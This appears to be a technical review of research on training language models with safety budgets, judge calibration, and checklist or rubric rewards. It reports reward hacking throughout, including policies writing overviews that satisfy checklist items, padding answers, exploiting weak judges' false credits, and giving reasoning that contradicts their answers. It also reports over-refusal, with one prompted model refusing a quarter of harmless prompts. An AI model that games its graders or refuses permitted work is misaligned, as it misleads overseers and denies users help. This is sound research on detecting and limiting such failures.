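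The way prompts are sorted may also have contributed to CRPG's result. In general chat, the false-refusal judge gives zero reward to every answer it classifies as a refusal, and no safety judge checks for harmful answers. CRPG trains against all those refusals, whereas CRRAFT only discards them, so CRPG would learn more strongly to avoid refusing. Xu and colleagues didn't test this, but running the safety judge on general-chat prompts too would be a simple way to do so.

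Part of the drop in refusals could also reflect judge error. The training judge and the final measurement both use classifiers to detect refusals. Both might miss an evasive reply that avoids the usual phrases but still doesn't answer the question.

### What the convergence theorem assumes

Xu and colleagues also give a theorem stating that, after $t$ CRPG updates, the gap between the policy's gated reward and the best achievable one is at most of order $1/\mathrm{poly}(t)$, as is the probability of a violation. With enough training, the policy should therefore come as close as desired to the best policy that never breaks a constraint.

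The theorem assumes that the policy with the highest gated reward satisfies every constraint with probability 1. This assumption fails if even a small share of prompts have no passing answer, for example because an instruction contradicts itself or the stored solution to a math problem is wrong. The theorem also requires "a few mild assumptions" that the paper does not list, and the paper includes no proof from which readers could infer them. The result covers only the basic update, without the KL factor and the subtracted average used in the experiments.

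In the theorem, a violation is whatever the judges mark as one. If a judge passes a certain kind of unsafe answer, a policy that always gives that kind of answer satisfies the constraint. CRPG's measured safety violations rose from 0.03 to 0.05 over 600 steps, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, because a different classifier counted them on prompts outside the training set.

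## Safety limits as budgets in group-relative training

Meta's gate gives no reward to an answer that breaks any rule. Developers can instead set a budget, the share of answers that may break a rule, and penalize violations only as heavily as needed to stay within the budget. A Lagrange multiplier sets the size of the penalty, and it rises while violations exceed the budget and falls while they are below it.

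Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, adapt this approach to GRPO. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ J_R(\pi) - \sum_{k} \lambda_k\big(J_{C_k}(\pi) - d_k\big),$$

where $J_R$ is the policy's average task reward, $J_{C_k}$ is its average cost under rule $k$, $d_k$ is the budget and $\lambda_k$ is the multiplier. Each answer costs 1 if it breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, so the average cost is the violation rate. After each training step, the multiplier changes in proportion to the gap between the latest measured rate $\hat C_k$ and the budget:

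$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta(\hat C_k - d_k)\big).$$

The developer chooses an acceptable violation rate, called the budget, and training adjusts the penalty multiplier toward the value that meets it. With a budget of 5 percent and a step size $\eta$ of 0.5, a violation rate of 12 percent raises the multiplier by 0.035, and a rate of 3 percent lowers it by 0.01.

Safe RLHF (2023) used a multiplier to limit harmful answers, with one learned model scoring helpfulness and another scoring harm. Its budget applied to the average harm score, so very safe answers could offset unsafe ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) reports a comparison in which about a third of Safe RLHF's answers in each batch were still unsafe late in training. The paper prevents the offsetting by counting negative harm scores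 as zero. Yes-or-no scores also prevent it, but a policy could still use its entire 5 percent budget on requests about weapons.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) states that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the trained model will meet its safety limit.

### How normalization cancels the multiplier

Girgis and colleagues show that the obvious way to use a budget with GRPO distorts the balance between reward and penalty. This method subtracts the penalty from the task reward and then normalizes the total within each group.

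Suppose four answers to a prompt all earn a task reward of 1, but the last two break a rule and lose $\lambda$, the penalty multiplier. The totals are 1, 1, $1-\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. Their mean is $1-\lambda/2$ and their standard deviation is $\lambda/2$, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1 for any positive $\lambda$.

The remedy is to normalize each signal first and apply the multipliers afterward:

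$$A_i = z(R_i) - \sum_k \lambda_k\, z(C_{k,i}),$$

where $z$ subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. In the example, the task rewards are equal and contribute nothing. The normalized costs are −1, −1, +1 and +1, so the advantages are now proportional to the multiplier.

| Answers | Normalized together, $\lambda=0.1$ | Normalized together, $\lambda=5$ | Normalized separately, $\lambda=0.1$ | Normalized separately, $\lambda=5$ |
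|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two that follow the rule | +1 | +1 | +0.1 | +5 |
| Two that break it | −1 | −1 | −0.1 | −5 |

If the task rewards differ, the multiplier doesn't cancel completely. Normalizing the total replaces $\lambda_k$ with $\lambda_k\,\sigma_{C_k}/\sigma_S$, where $\sigma_{C_k}$ and $\sigma_S$ are the standard deviations of the cost and the total within the group. The penalty's real weight therefore varies from group to group, and raising one multiplier also changes the weight of the task reward and every other penalty.

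Girgis and colleagues first tested this on a simulated agent that had to cross a grid without stepping on lava or running its battery low, with a budget of 1 percent for each. When they normalized the total, violations soon fell almost to zero and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. In a version with fixed penalties, a weight of just 0.01 nearly eliminated visits to lava. The agent earned a reward only for reaching its goal, so many groups probably resembled the four-answer example. With separate normalization, the agent used its budget and reached the goal more often. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes the same effect in language-model agents, where normalization can turn a tiny added reward into a very large advantage if every attempt in a group fails.

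The penalty can also end up too weak. When Girgis and colleagues normalized the total in a driving test, the model didn't reach the target, even though the rule against leaving the drivable area had almost all the weight.

GDPO, the NVIDIA method, separately normalizes ordinary rewards that have fixed weights. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to use software tools and averaged the results of five runs. With GDPO, the model reached 32.8 percent accuracy and used the correct format 80.7 percent of the time, compared with 30.2 and 76.3 percent with GRPO.

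They also tried leaving out the division by the standard deviation. That would preserve the multiplier in the four-answer example, but their model never learned the format. The reward for correct tool calls ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so the tool-call reward may have outweighed the format reward.

GDPO adds the signals, then normalizes once more across the whole batch. If every group looked like the four-answer example, this step would again cancel a multiplier. In a mixed batch, the multiplier still changes how much a penalty counts relative to the other signals.

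Girgis and colleagues also tested budgets on grade-school math problems. They rewarded short solutions and set budgets for wrong answers and formatting errors. With separate normalization, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 88.7 percent of the problems correctly, compared with 73.1 percent when they normalized the total and 76.8 percent with GDPO. Its solutions were about twice as long as those from the other two methods. PPO with multipliers, which doesn't normalize within groups, reached 89.1 percent but needed a value network.

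### Calibrating a judge to a budget

*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) studies vision-language models, which answer requests that combine text and images. The harmful part of a request may be only in the image, while the text just asks for detailed steps. Han trained a 2-billion-parameter model with two budgets of 10 percent, one for harmful help and one for refusing harmless requests. The judge was an open 4-billion-parameter model that estimated the probability of each violation.

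Within a group, this judge's scores determine which answers the policy should favor, so their order matters. The judge's average score across a batch determines whether the multiplier rises or falls, so that average has to match the true violation rate. If the average is too high by $b$ and the multiplier settles, the true rate will be $d-b$.

Han's judge estimated the refusal rate on harmless prompts at 18 percent, while the rate according to labels was 2 percent. With this 16-point overestimate, meeting the 10 percent budget would have required a true rate of −6 percent, which is impossible. The multiplier therefore kept rising and penalized refusals that were already rare, and the harm budget had little effect.

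An average that is too low has the opposite effect. Han tested this by cubing a second judge's probabilities, which preserves their order but turns 0.5 into 0.125. The multiplier for harm fell to zero, and the policy gave harmful help on 12.2 percent of new adversarial prompts, up from 7.5 percent with the original scores.

To correct such bias, Han samples answers to the training prompts during a run without budgets and has another language model label a few hundred of them. An isotonic map, a step function that never decreases, then converts the judge's scores into the rates found in the labels. For example, if only one of 50 answers with scores near 0.2 is labeled a refusal, the map changes 0.2 to about 0.02. This correction reduced the average bias to about one percentage point.

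Han uses the corrected scores only for the penalty and for updating the multiplier. The base reward keeps the original scores because the step function gives many different answers the same value, which would erase differences that GRPO learns from.

| Training (average of three runs) | Judge scores used for the budgets | Harmful help on new prompts (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, no budget | none | 8.9 |
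| Budgets, total normalized | calibrated | 10.2 |
| Budgets, signals normalized separately | original | 7.6 |
| Budgets, signals normalized separately | calibrated | 4.8 |

Calibration didn't help when Han normalized the total, and separate normalization helped only a little without calibration. The lower harm rate came with slightly more over-refusal. Refusals rose from 1.3 to 4.0 percent on 100 harmless prompts that look risky, a difference of about three prompts. Instructing the untrained model to decline harmful requests reduced the harm rate to 5.0 percent, but the model then refused 25 percent of the harmless prompts.

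The same model supplied the calibration labels and measured harm in the final test, which could favor the calibrated runs, but labels from a different model gave similar results. In a human check of 200 answers, the original model flagged 72 percent of those the annotator considered harmful, so the absolute rates are less certain than the improvement.

A budget also applies only to the prompts used in training. On HADES, a set of image-based attacks that training didn't include, calibrated budgets reduced harm from 28.9 to 12.8 percent, still above the 10 percent limit.

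### Missed referrals in simulated consultations

Budgets can fail even when the costs are exact. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GPAGENTBENCH-2K*, built simulated primary-care consultations from real patient records. An agent questions the patient, orders examinations and tests, then treats the patient or refers them to a specialist. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO and with the constrained method, normalizing each signal separately.

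| Training | Missed referrals (percent) | Unnecessary referrals (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 89.6 | 21.1 |
| GRPO | 83.6 | 28.5 |
| GRPO with constraints | 82.1 | 26.1 |

The constrained model missed about 165 of the 201 required referrals, only three fewer than plain GRPO. A program compared each final decision with a label that two physicians had checked, so a biased judge can't explain this result.

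The design of the cost is a more likely explanation, because it treats a missed referral and an unnecessary one as the same error. Of the 485 test patients, 284 didn't need a referral, so a model that never referred anyone would be wrong for 41 percent of patients. By this measure, it would be safer than the constrained model, which was wrong for 49 percent. A separate budget for missed referrals would at least penalize the more dangerous error directly.

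The budget was also zero, so the multiplier could never fall, and once it reached its cap of 6 it worked like a fixed penalty. Even a large multiplier has no effect if every attempt in a group contains the same mistake, because the normalized costs are then all zero. The untrained model missed nine out of ten required referrals, so such groups were probably common. Chen and colleagues don't test these explanations separately.

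### Budgets compared with all-or-nothing gates

A gate also provides no training signal when every answer in a group breaks a rule. A budget can be worse in this case, because the task reward still counts. If all four answers in a group are phishing emails, a budget with separate normalization reinforces the most helpful one.

Budgets have an advantage when a policy often breaks one rule but still does other things well. The driving benchmark is a useful test because its score is a gate that drops to zero after an at-fault collision or any of three other violations. A model scored 0.651 on real scenes before reinforcement learning. Using the gated score as GRPO's reward lowered this to 0.612, while budgets with separate normalization raised it to 0.774. Girgis and colleagues attribute the difference to the gate's sparse learning signal. The model trained with budgets still caused collisions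 in 4.3 percent of those scenes, above its budget of 1 percent.

Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful GRPO*, made a similar comparison with a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. The model often gave a correct answer that contradicted its written reasoning, so they used judges to check the reasoning during training.

| Training | Correct answers (percent) | Reasoning contradicts the answer (percent) |
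|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 65.2 | 26.1 |
| Gate | 63.5 | 19.6 |
| Checks added to the reward | 65.0 | 4.2 |
| Fixed penalties, normalized separately | 66.3 | 1.1 |
| Budgets, normalized separately | 67.2 | 1.7 |

The gate did worst of the four methods that used the checks, but it also used GRPO's ordinary normalization. Fixed penalties with separate normalization did nearly as well as budgets, so normalization probably accounts for most of the gain. Kancheti and colleagues also had to measure contradictions only among correct answers. Otherwise, the policy could have stayed within its budget by writing consistent reasoning for wrong answers.

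When a safety limit works as a gate, the judge has to be right about each answer, because each verdict decides an entire reward. With a budget, the judge's scores need to be accurate on average and rank the answers within each group reliably. Random errors that cancel out across a batch barely change the multiplier, but they still add noise to the comparison between answers.

Suppose a judge wrongly marks 8 percent of good answers as violations. Under a gate, those answers lose their reward and the other 92 percent still earn theirs. Under a budget of 5 percent, the measured violation rate stays above the limit even if the policy never breaks the rule. The multiplier therefore rises to its cap, and the policy moves toward answers the judge is less likely to flag.

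If the judge misses 40 percent of real violations, a gate rewards those but still gives nothing to the violations the judge catches. With the same judge and a 5 percent budget, the true violation rate can reach 8.3 percent before the measured rate exceeds the limit. Below that level, the multiplier falls to zero, and violations then carry no penalty, even when the judge catches them.

Calibration can correct the average in both cases, but it can't identify which violations the judge missed. The correction can also become outdated as the policy changes. Han's judge overstated refusals by 14 to 18 points throughout training, but its bias on harm changed with the policy, so Han took the labels from a whole training run instead of only from the starting model.

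## Checklists and rubrics compared with learned reward models

Fixed rules suit safety training because the same few requirements apply to many prompts. Ordinary requests, such as those for a translation, a lesson plan or a diagnosis, have much less in common, so researchers have a language model write separate criteria for each prompt. Three studies from 2025 trained policies on such criteria and compared the results with training on other rewards, including holistic scores.

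Better results would not by themselves show that the criteria are harder to game. A comparison of two finished models covers only one point in each model's training, so it can miss the later decline that marks overoptimization.

### A checklist for each instruction

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write checklists for 130,000 instructions from WildChat. Each item is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the text contains three commas, and an acceptable response must satisfy every item.

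The simplest method is to ask a large model to turn the instruction into a checklist, but the checklist may mostly repeat the instruction. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore had four smaller models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, answer the instruction first. The large model then used their answers to list the ways an answer could fail, and gave each item a weight from 0 to 100.

They wanted each item to be objective, so that a program could often check it, and atomic, so that it concerned a single aspect of the answer. Both properties make judging easier, which matters most for avoiding undeserved credit. In reinforcement learning, giving undeserved credit often does more harm than withholding deserved credit, because training makes the credited behavior more common. If an item asks "Is the plan detailed and realistic?", a judge may say yes to a plan that is only detailed.

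In a manual check of 50 instructions, checklists based on sample answers scored 90 percent for atomicity, compared with 68 percent for checklists written from the instruction alone. The evidence conflicts on comprehensiveness, which measures whether a checklist leaves out criteria. Checklists based on sample answers scored higher in the manual check (82 percent versus 74 percent) but lower when GPT-4o rated checklists for 500 instructions (65 percent versus 69 percent).

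The 72-billion-parameter model rates an answer from 0 to 100 on each item, and the method averages 25 ratings per item to reduce random variation. If an item concerns an exact feature of the text, such as a required keyword, the model also writes a short program to check it. The program's result counts as 0 or 100, and the item's score is the average of that result and the model's mean rating. The reward is the weighted average of the item scores.

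One instruction asked for a Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?", and one answer mixed Spanish with fragments of other languages. The program scored this answer 100, but the judge scored it 0. When the same judge model rated whole answers without a checklist, it gave both this answer and a correct translation 100.

This judging takes a lot of compute. Scoring the training answers took 92 hours on eight H100 chips with 25 ratings per item, or 40 hours with five. Five ratings did about as well as 25 on two of the three benchmarks that Viswanathan and colleagues checked.

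### Checklists against two reward models

The policy was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had already been post-trained. It wrote two answers to each prompt, and Viswanathan and colleagues kept the 40 percent of pairs whose scores differed most on at least one checklist item. They then trained the policy with DPO to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

The comparison runs used the same prompts, starting model and training method as the checklist training, but took their scores from two existing reward models, Skywork (27 billion parameters) and ArmoRM (8 billion). In another run, the 72-billion-parameter judge gave each answer an overall rating without a checklist.

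| Source of the scores | IFEval, strict | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Judge without checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Judge and programs with checklists | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

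InFoBench and FollowBench, like IFEval, test whether answers meet stated requirements. The FollowBench column shows how often an answer met every requirement, and the AlpacaEval column gives length-corrected scores.

Only checklist scores led to gains on every benchmark, although the gain on IFEval was just 0.1 points under strict scoring. Under looser scoring, which tidies up each answer before checking it, the result rose from 75.0 to 77.3. The reward model Skywork did better on the two tests of general answers, so the paper's title is too broad. Checklists did best on the three benchmarks that count satisfied requirements, which is also what checklists reward.

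The run without a checklist is the closest comparison, because it used the same judge. Adding checklists and programs raised the five scores by 3.6 to 8 points. On FollowBench, checklists without programs scored 73.8, 3.5 points more than the judge alone, so the written items accounted for most of the gain there. The comparison with the reward models is less even, because the checklist judge was much larger than either of them and the researchers did not train them on the same data.

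The checklist reward was also worse than Skywork at predicting preferences. On RewardBench's safety comparisons, it scored the better answer higher 71.4 percent of the time, compared with 93.0 percent for Skywork. Viswanathan and colleagues say their method is no substitute for safety training.

Scripts grade IFEval responses, so the scores don't depend on a language-model judge. The researchers don't name the models that graded the other four benchmarks, so it's unclear whether those graders shared any weaknesses with the training judge.

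### Overviews in place of answers

In early experiments, the policy sometimes wrote a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. Suppose a user asks for a 16-week history course with two midterms and a final exam, and a checklist item requires the response to specify those exams. An overview could pass by mentioning all three without setting out the course.

The problem is a missing criterion, because the overview does satisfy the item. To fix it, Viswanathan and colleagues added one requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. The answer must directly address the request without excessive or irrelevant material, and its tone must suit the context. This puts two demands into one item, despite the preference for atomic ones, and relies on the kind of broad judgment that checklists were supposed to reduce. Viswanathan and colleagues don't report how common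 the overviews were before or after the change.

The problem appeared under fairly mild optimization. Because DPO doesn't score new answers during training, the policy had little opportunity to find answers that exploited the checklist. The final results show that checklists can provide a useful training signal, but they provide little evidence of how reliable the repaired checklists would be under reinforcement learning.

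### HealthBench

The other two studies did use reinforcement learning, and both tested their medical models on HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 realistic health conversations. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians from 60 countries took part. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, and BiopharmaTrend reports 48,562 criteria in total, or about ten per conversation. According to TechRound, a criterion can add as many as ten points, or subtract points if an answer misleads the user. A grader based on GPT-4.1 checks the criteria, and each conversation receives a score from 0 to 1.

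Doctors wrote HealthBench's criteria, so it can reveal some omissions in a training rubric written by a language model. But it scores answers much as a rubric reward does, so a policy that learned to include more checkable details might do well on HealthBench while its answers got worse overall. Mahmoud and colleagues later looked for this pattern using judges that didn't see the rubric.

### Explicit and implicit aggregation

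Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, generated rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. An OpenAI model, either GPT-4o or o3-mini, wrote each rubric from the question and a reference answer. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, and the model labeled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.

The researchers then tried both explicit and implicit aggregation. Explicit aggregation used the formula from the warfarin example, with weights of 1 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.8 for avoiding a pitfall. In implicit aggregation, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10.

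The choice matters in one of the medical questions, where a user asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is to start with only about 150, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is risky. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important criteria, one optional criterion and one pitfall, with a total weight of 5.2.

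Under explicit aggregation, an answer can earn 2.4 points for applying the formula correctly, showing its steps and using the patient's data, even if it then recommends the wrong dose, the full 780. An answer that says only to give about 150 earns 1.8 points, for the correct dose and for avoiding the pitfall. A judge that scores with the whole rubric in view can let the wrong dose outweigh everything else in the first answer, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

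Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with each kind of reward. The table below shows the results from the 2025 version of their paper, with HealthBench scores multiplied by 100. GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and its column shows the average and standard deviation over four test runs.

| Reward | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond (percent correct) |
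|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.2 | 30.3 ± 2.9 |
| Plain rating from 1 to 10 | 24.9 | 34.1 ± 1.0 |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.6 | 37.8 ± 3.5 |
| Four generic criteria, explicit | 24.7 | 34.9 ± 3.7 |
| o3-mini rubrics, explicit | 25.6 | 33.3 ± 5.0 |
| GPT-4o rubrics, explicit | 29.8 | 30.3 ± 2.0 |
| o3-mini rubrics, implicit | 31.1 | 38.6 ± 4.1 |
| GPT-4o rubrics, implicit | 31.9 | 36.6 ± 1.9 |

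The best rubric runs beat the plain rating by a relative 28 percent on HealthBench and 13 percent on GPQA-Diamond. Gunjal and colleagues changed these figures to 31 and 7 percent in the version published at ICLR 2026.

Implicit aggregation did better with both sets of rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a judge, unlike fixed weights, can adjust the balance between criteria for each prompt. In a further experiment with implicit aggregation, removing the importance labels raised the HealthBench score slightly, from 37.2 to 38.8, so the labels evidently weren't necessary. With implicit aggregation, however, a developer has to run a separate check to track judge errors on individual criteria.

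### Where the gain over a plain rating came from

All these runs used the same starting model, training algorithm and judge (GPT-4o mini), and runs within each subject used the same questions. However, the rubrics gave the judge information from the reference answers, which it did not receive when giving a plain rating.

When the judge compared each answer directly with the reference, without a rubric, the policy scored 31.6 on HealthBench, almost as high as in the best rubric run. Generic criteria, such as being correct and concise, did no better than the plain rating. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from information about the particular question, and it made little difference whether the judge got that information from a rubric or from the reference answer.

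Rubrics did seem to help judges in another test. Gunjal and colleagues took 3,027 expert-approved answers to HealthBench prompts and had o3 write a worse version of each. Judges of various sizes gave the better answer a higher rating more often when they had a rubric, even one written without a reference answer, and smaller judges benefited most.

Training with different judges gave less regular results. Rubrics raised the policy's score from 22.0 to 26.7 with a 7-billion-parameter judge, but only from 24.9 to 25.0 with a 14-billion-parameter judge. The larger gain could be valuable to developers limited to a small judge, but one run per judge is too little to establish a pattern.

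GPT-4o mini also graded the final HealthBench answers, in place of the benchmark's usual GPT-4.1 grader, so the test could repeat the training judge's errors. The physicians' criteria differ from the training rubrics, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. GPQA-Diamond is a better check because its questions have known answers. However, the largest gain there over a plain rating was 4.5 points, with a standard deviation of about 4 points for the rubric run.

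The study also doesn't include a learned reward model as a baseline. It compares two ways of prompting a judge, so it can't show whether rubrics are harder to game than a score learned from preferences.

### Errors among the best answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that overoptimization comes mainly from a reward's errors among the highest-quality answers, which they call the high-reward tail.

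Their argument starts from the policy that maximizes reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The trained policy $\pi_r$ gives each answer the probability it had under the starting policy $\pi_0$, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. A smaller $\beta$ means heavier optimization.

Now rank the starting policy's answers by true quality, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and suppose that the reward only puts them in a different order. Let $u$ be an answer's rank under the reward and $q(u)$ its true rank. The chance that the trained policy's answer beats one from the starting policy is then

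$$\text{win rate} = \frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\, du}.$$

This is an average of true quality that gives exponentially more weight to answers the reward ranks highly. The KL divergence depends only on $\beta$, so we can compare rewards with different errors at the same distance from the starting policy. For example, the formula gives these win rates for a perfect reward and for two rewards that each reverse the order of half the answers.

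| Reward | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.2$ | $\beta = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct order (percent) | 58.2 | 80.7 | 98.0 |
| Worst half reversed (percent) | 56.6 | 79.2 | 98.0 |
| Best half reversed (percent) | 55.6 | 63.2 | 52.0 |
| KL divergence | 0.04 | 0.65 | 2.9 |

With light optimization, reversing the reward's ranking of either the worst or the best half of answers does little harm. With heavy optimization, reversing the worst half still has no visible effect, because the policy almost never gives those answers, but reversing the best half makes the win rate rise and then fall, as in Gao's experiments. Zhang and colleagues also calculate that a reward that ranks only the top tenth of answers correctly can bring the policy close to the ideal win rate at moderate KL divergence.

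The proof assumes that equally good answers get equal rewards. A reward model that favors length violates this assumption by scoring the longer of two equally good answers higher. The conclusion about the top of the ranking probably still holds, but it then applies to the ranking by reward, which may put bad answers at the top.

Suppose 1 percent of the starting policy's answers exploit a judge error and therefore receive the highest rewards. The trained policy, under the same exponential weighting, gives these answers 1.6 percent of the time at $\beta = 1$ but 39 percent at $\beta = 0.02$. A reward therefore has to both rank excellent answers correctly and keep bad answers out of the top ranks.

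### Refining criteria with excellent answers

Building a reward that can rank excellent answers requires examples of them, which the starting policy rarely produces. Stronger models can supply these examples, but a reward model trained on them may learn to recognize those models' style. Zhang and colleagues expect rubrics to avoid this problem because a judge checks only for the listed features.

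Rubrics have a different weakness at the top, which is that several good answers may earn the same score. The method breaks such ties in repeated rounds:

1. A judge scores a pool of answers to the prompt with the current rubric.
2. GPT-4.1 compares the two highest-scoring answers and looks for differences in quality.
3. It revises the rubric to reflect those differences, and the next round starts with the new rubric.

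One prompt described a girl with chills, double vision and a swollen optic disc. Two answers by Gemini 2.5 Pro both diagnosed a blood clot in the cavernous sinus, behind the eyes, and both scored 18 of 20 points on the rubric. GPT-4.1 then added criteria, including one that called for an urgent scan to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer had recommended. Under the revised rubric, the answers scored 25 and 22 of 27. GRPO would have given the tied answers equal advantages, but with the revised scores it can favor the more complete one.

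Zhang and colleagues found that comparing pairs of answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro improved the rubrics' accuracy more among high-quality answers, while comparing pairs from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite improved it more among low-quality ones. The weaker pairs also led to penalties and prohibitions somewhat more often. Since a bad answer with a high score can do so much damage, a developer worried about gaming would probably want to use both kinds of pairs. *OpenRubrics*, by Liu, Xu and colleagues, also derives criteria by contrasting answers, and includes both explicit constraints and more general principles.

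### Refined rubrics against a reward model

Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with GRPO on several prompt sets. On the medical prompts, they also trained it with ordinary reward models. The win rates below are against Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. The HealthBench scores are again multiplied by 100.

| Reward | Win rate (percent) | HealthBench |
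|---|---|---|
| Reward model, policy's own answers | 26.8 | 30.4 |
| Reward model, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers | 22.4 | 28.0 |
| Reward model, both kinds of answer | 30.7 | 30.3 |
| Initial rubrics | 21.7 | 30.0 |
| Rubrics refined on one good pair | 22.4 | 29.1 |
| Rubrics refined on one great pair | 26.5 | 31.6 |
| Rubrics refined on four great pairs | 31.4 | 33.5 |
| Rubrics refined on four great, varied pairs | 34.4 | 35.1 |

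The initial rubrics had a lower win rate than the reward model trained on the policy's own answers, and about the same HealthBench score. Only rubrics refined on several pairs of great answers beat every reward model on both measures. The most varied pairs used answers from 16 leading models.

Zhang and colleagues used the same starting policy, prompts and GRPO settings for both kinds of reward. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, chose the preferred answers for training the reward models, and picked the winning answers in the final evaluation. Following Gao, they used one model for all three tasks so that a disagreement between the source of the training data and the final judge could not affect the results. The win rates therefore measure how well each reward conveyed GPT-4.1's preferences, and people might have preferred different answers.

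But the rubrics had several advantages. GPT-4.1-mini checked the criteria during training, while the reward model was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The reward model learned from one or two comparisons per prompt, whereas each rubric contained several criteria written for its prompt. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that others have trained successful reward models on up to 20 million examples. Their comparison is stronger evidence for using rubrics where data is scarce, as it often is in medicine, than for using them in general.

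Adding comparisons of Gemini's answers raised the reward model's win rate from 26.8 to 30.7 percent but left its HealthBench score unchanged. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the policy had learned superficial features that GPT-4.1 favored, a form of gaming, without giving better medical answers. Refining the rubrics raised both measures. But HealthBench, like a rubric, rewards specific, listed content, so it isn't a neutral test of the two methods.

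Zhang and colleagues also extended the training on medical and financial prompts to test how long the rewards would remain effective. Rubrics refined on better and more varied answers led to less overoptimization than the initial rubrics or those refined on a single pair of answers. Because these longer runs compared rubrics only with other rubrics, they show that the choice of criteria affects how soon a policy starts to exploit them, but not whether a learned reward model would have failed sooner.

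## Reward hacking in Scale AI's medical and science training runs

To see how a rubric reward fails, researchers have to score the policy's answers throughout training with judges that play no part in the reward. Mahmoud and colleagues did this at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. Three of them had also worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*, which helped establish the method they were testing.

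Scale AI's four main runs started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used GRPO, with 16 answers per prompt and a small KL penalty. Two runs used medical prompts and two used science prompts, all from RubricHub, a public collection of prompts with rubrics written by language models. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o mini as a weak judge, and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, as a strong judge. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge credited, as in the warfarin example, but each prompt had about 26 criteria instead of four.

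At regular checkpoints, a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the policy's answers to 300 prompts against the same rubrics. The panel's reward counts a criterion as met only if all three judges mark it as met. Because the rubrics stay the same, any difference between the panel's reward and the training reward comes from the judges.

### Judge errors during training

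Mahmoud and colleagues measured judge error with an exploitation rate. For each stretch of training, they calculated the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel judges rejected. Suppose the training judge newly credits 40 criteria, and the panel unanimously accepts 10, splits on 4 and unanimously rejects 26. The exploitation rate is 26 out of 40, or 65 percent. The four split decisions don't count as errors, even if two of the three judges rejected the criterion.

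| | Medicine, weak judge | Medicine, strong judge | Science, weak judge | Science, strong judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's agreement with the panel before training (percent) | 82.9 | 92.1 | 75.8 | 92.1 |
| Verdicts that wrongly gave credit before training (percent) | 10.3 | 4.8 | 19.8 | 5.5 |
| Exploitation rate during training (percent) | 39, rising to 65 | 15 to 21 | 63, rising to 75 | 19 to 28 |
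| Growth in answer length | 4.1 times | 2.8 times | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |

The rise in these rates during training indicates hacking. By the end of the medical run, about two in three of the policy's new gains with the weak judge were recognized by no panel member. The high starting rates are not evidence of hacking by themselves, because most criteria are unmet at first and even a modest error rate then produces many false credits. If an answer really meets 30 percent of the medical criteria, the weak judge's error rates imply that about 31 percent of the credits it gives are wrong before training begins.

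Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge, using Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Both earned more reward from the panel than the 7-billion-parameter model, but their exploitation rates also started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 percentage points.

Training with the weak judge still improved the policy. In medicine, the panel's reward rose from 24.6 percent to a peak of about 38, then fell to 36.0 while the training judge's score kept improving. In science, the panel's reward rose from 30.2 to 35.7 percent and ended at 35.3. HealthBench scores rose from 21.4 to 29.3 with the weak judge, then lost about a fifth of that gain. With the strong judge, they reached 31.9 and ended at 31.6.

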